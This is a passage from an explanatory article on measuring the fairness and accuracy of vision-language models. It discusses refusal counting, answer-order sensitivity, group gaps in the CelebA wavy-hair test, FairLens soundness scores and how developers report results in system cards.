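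Leaving refusals out removes the gap but hides the fact that people in group B get an answer less often. It can also raise the score of a model that refuses the hardest images. The safest option is to publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for each group, so that readers can calculate any of these scores.

Refusals can be too common for any of these rules to work. When Tan and colleagues asked models to describe the ethnic and cultural background of people in FairFace, the LLaVA-1.6 models refused for 26% to 47% of the photographs. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model refused for 81.1%, and the 90-billion-parameter one for 95.0%. The researchers left out the accuracies of all these models, which makes sense because the few photographs that Llama described may not be typical.

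For some requests, a refusal is the right answer. In its system card for GPT-4V, a 2023 vision model, OpenAI counted refusals to identify people in photographs as successes. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported reducing its accuracy at identifying them to 0%.

### The order of the options

In visual entailment, a model is given a picture and a sentence and must classify whether the picture shows that the sentence is true (entailment), shows that it is false (contradiction), or doesn't settle the matter (neutral). Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, on this task. They asked the model about each of 14,740 test items six times, once for every possible order of the three answers.

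The model's average accuracy was 41.0%, only about two points better than the 38.8% it would get by always answering "contradiction", the most common class. Uniform guessing would get 33.3%. The model gave the same answer in all six orders for 7,106 items, two different answers for 6,647, and all three for 964.

The researchers also counted an item as correct only if at least four of the six answers were right, which lowered accuracy to 33.7%. Under this stricter rule, the chance level depends on how consistently a model guesses. A guesser that picks a new answer at random each time would get 10% of the items correct, while one that repeats its first guess would get 33.3%. Llama was consistent on about half the items, so a fair baseline for its 33.7% lies somewhere between those two figures.

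Pitta and colleagues give results by class for two of the orders. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (answers naming the class + items in the class)

Since they also report how often the model gave each answer, readers can calculate the accuracy on each class. When combined, these per-class results match the published overall accuracies.

| | Entailment listed first, neutral last | Contradiction listed first, entailment last |
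|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy on entailment | 86% | 98% |
| Accuracy on neutral | 27% | 4% |
| Accuracy on contradiction | 19% | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | 44% | 39% |
| F1 for neutral | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| F1 for contradiction | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Reordering the answer options changed overall accuracy by only three points, but accuracy on neutral items fell from 27% to 4%. The model answered "entailment" 57% of the time when that option came first and 83% when it came last. Pitta and colleagues suggest that the model may favour the last option. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model chose "entailment" too often in both orders.

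Neutral has the lowest F1 in both columns. In the first order, the model found a smaller share of the contradictions than of the neutral cases, but contradiction still has a higher F1 because the model was right about 76% of the time when it answered "contradiction", compared with 21% when it answered "neutral".

The researchers then replaced every picture with a black image. Accuracy was 36.0% and 36.9% in the two orders, so the real pictures had added only 8.5 and 4.4 points. The model often described things it couldn't have seen, such as two people in basketball jerseys. This control is useful for any model that answers in words, because it measures how well the model does from the text of the question alone.

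Training the model on the task raised its accuracy to 83.3%, so the low scores don't mean the task is impossible or most of the labels are wrong. The study covers one small model and one run of each experiment. Newer models may be much less sensitive to order.

The effect was smaller in *Melange*, which averaged results over 23 models. The models chose the neutral answer 66.7% of the time when it was option C, 60.9% when it was A and 61.6% when it was B. The neutral answer appears about equally often in each position, so the preference for C mostly cancels out in the total. *FairLens* instead shows every model the options in the same order. That makes the test repeatable but doesn't remove the effect, since one model may favour the first option and another the last.

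A tester can try all six orders of three options, but the seven race categories of FairFace have 5,040 orders. For a list that long, the tester can instead rotate the labels so that each appears once in each position, which takes seven runs.

### Wavy hair in CelebA

The benchmark by Tan and colleagues compares three types of model on the same tasks: networks trained for the task, CLIP and its debiased variants, and large models that answer in words. In the wavy-hair test, about 32% of the people have wavy hair, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 68% of the time.

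The published scores don't directly show whether each model did better on men or women, but readers can work it out. Women appear in 58% of the portraits, so a model's overall accuracy is closer to its score on women than to its score on men.

| Model | Accuracy | Worst group | Gap (points) | More accurate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the task | 86.6% | 83.8% | 6.8 | men |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 80.5% | 7.6 | men |
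| CLIP | 74.1% | 67.4% | 16.0 | men |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 4.5 | men |
| FairerCLIP | 73.8% | 67.3% | 15.6 | men |
| CLIP with SFID | 72.1% | 66.4% | 13.7 | men |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 66.0% | 4.7 | women |
| BLIP2 | 47.4% | 36.8% | 18.1 | women |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 32.7% | 20.8 | women |
| *Always "no" (estimate)* | *68%* | *55%* | *31* | *men* |

The last row requires the shares of men and women with wavy hair, which can be estimated from another result. With one wording of the question, Qwen2.5-VL 32B scored 33.5% overall, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Its accuracy was 15% on men and 46% on women, so probably just under 15% of the men and just under 46% of the women have wavy hair.

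BLIP2 and LLaVA scored below both a coin flip (50%) and the majority baseline (68%). These scores don't show that the models mistook wavy hair for straight, because a guesser that ignores the picture can score anywhere from 32% to 68%, depending on how often it answers "yes". LLaVA's group accuracies and fairness scores suggest that it answered "yes" for about 85% of the portraits, finding nearly all the wavy hair but also reporting it for about 80% of the people without it. Its balanced accuracy would then be a little under 60%, so it had some ability to recognise wavy hair but answered "yes" far too often. Reversing all its answers would raise its accuracy to 55.2% but lower its balanced accuracy to a little over 40%.

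Qwen2.5-VL 72B shows the opposite problem with top-1 accuracy. Its 68.8% is about what always answering "no" would score, but the same calculation puts its balanced accuracy near 70%. Llama 4 Scout was much more accurate overall and for both groups, though its gap was three points larger than Qwen's.

Because wavy hair is rarer among the men, answering "yes" too often lowers accuracy more for men, while answering "no" too often lowers it more for women. Methods intended to remove gender information from CLIP don't directly address this effect. FairerCLIP reduced the gap between men and women by only 0.4 points and SFID by 2.3, and both slightly lowered accuracy.

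The wording of the question can change which answer a model prefers. With the original question, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy differed by 1.8 points between men and women. When the researchers told it to classify the hair texture and output "Yes" or "No", its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.8%, but the gap grew to 23.6 points, with 88.6% accuracy on men and 65.0% on women. Tan and colleagues describe fairness as broadly consistent across wordings apart from a few extreme cases. For this task, though, a gap measured with one wording is weak evidence about the model in general.

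Increasing model size didn't reliably help either. On wavy hair, Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.0% with 7 billion parameters, 42.6% with 32 billion and 68.8% with 72 billion. Across five datasets, LLaVA-1.6's average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8% between its smallest and largest versions, but its average gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

These models can be more accurate than trained networks. On gender in UTKFace, another set of face photographs, all four of the large models in the table reached about 97%, compared with 92.8% for the trained network.

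### Questions a picture can't answer

*FairLens* (September 2026) asks models about 1,505 face photographs in the settings of hiring, law and healthcare. For 17 of its 38 multiple-choice questions, the right answer follows from the wording, which may state that a candidate is qualified and ask whether to invite them to an interview. The other 21 ask for something that a face can't show, such as whether someone is a nurse or a doctor, and the right answer is "cannot tell".

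Accuracy by group is the wrong measure for the second type because it can reward stereotyped answers and penalise the only answer that the picture supports. Suppose a tester knows that 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are doctors, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are doctors. A model that calls every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is 80% accurate in both groups, with no gap between them. A model that always answers "cannot tell" scores zero.

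The researchers instead measure soundness, the share of answers that follow the evidence in the question or decline to judge when there is none. They average it over the three settings. The table gives results for five of the eight models they tested, and the score for always answering "cannot tell", calculated from the list of questions.

| | Hiring | Legal | Healthcare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
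| "Cannot tell" is right for | 6 of 21 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | |
| Ovis2.5 | 98.5% | 84.3% | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| InternVL3 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 86.4% | 77.7% | 77.1% |
| *Always "cannot tell"* | *28.6%* | *88.9%* | *87.5%* | *68.3%* |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.0% | 45.7% | 56.8% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 54.2% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 21.9% |

All eight models did worse on the legal questions than a model that always answered "cannot tell", and four also had a lower average than that model. Always answering "cannot tell" scores badly on the hiring questions because most of them provide the evidence for an answer, so the test needs both types of question.

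Soundness is harder to measure when models answer in words. *FairLens* treats any reply that doesn't match a listed option as incorrect, so a model that declines in its own words could lose marks on questions where declining is right, unless the matching rule maps the reply to "cannot tell".

The researchers also compare how often each group gets an unfavourable answer, such as "sick" or "suspect". On the healthcare questions, 0.1% of InternVL3's answers for Asian faces were unfavourable, compared with 0.9% for Black faces. The difference is only 0.8 points, but the second rate is nine times the first. Llama's rates for men and women were 58.0% and 46.2%, a difference of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio of nine is very uncertain, because there were 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions, so 0.1% is about one answer. Two more unfavourable answers would have reduced the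 ratio to about three.

A model can make sound choices among fixed options and still give unsound explanations. InternVL3's soundness was 88.1%, but a language model acting as judge flagged 10.0% of its free-text answers as biased. GPT-5.2 had lower soundness, 77.1%, but the judge flagged only 1.8% of its answers.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their own tests in documents called system cards or model cards. In a short section on images, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combined text and pictures. The section breaks the results down by type of request, such as hate, but not by what the pictures show or by the demographic group of the people in them. A safe-response rate also doesn't measure recognition, since a model can respond safely without identifying anything in the picture.

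Google reports the image understanding of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from 2025, as a total score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many disciplines. The four models it compares score from 62.3% to 71.7%. Google could split these scores by discipline without new test runs, because it already has the models' answers to each question.

The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's responses to prompts about bias as similar to those of earlier models. That description is too general to show whether results improved for one group and got worse for another.

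Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results about three weeks after release because of a mistake in the test setup. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows when each card was last updated, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who quotes a score should give the date of the version they used.

Large developers sometimes publish results by group, as Google did for SigLIP 2 and Meta did with FACET. Both evaluations use a fixed set of labels, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks.

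Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that because fairness depends on context, nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a general-purpose system in advance, but one can specify the processes that its providers and deployers should follow. This is a good reason not to expect a developer to test every possible use, but a weaker reason for the developer to publish only totals from tests it has already run. A company that uses the model to sort photographs knows its labels and can collect pictures like those its users will send, so it is better placed than the developer to measure accuracy and refusals for each group.
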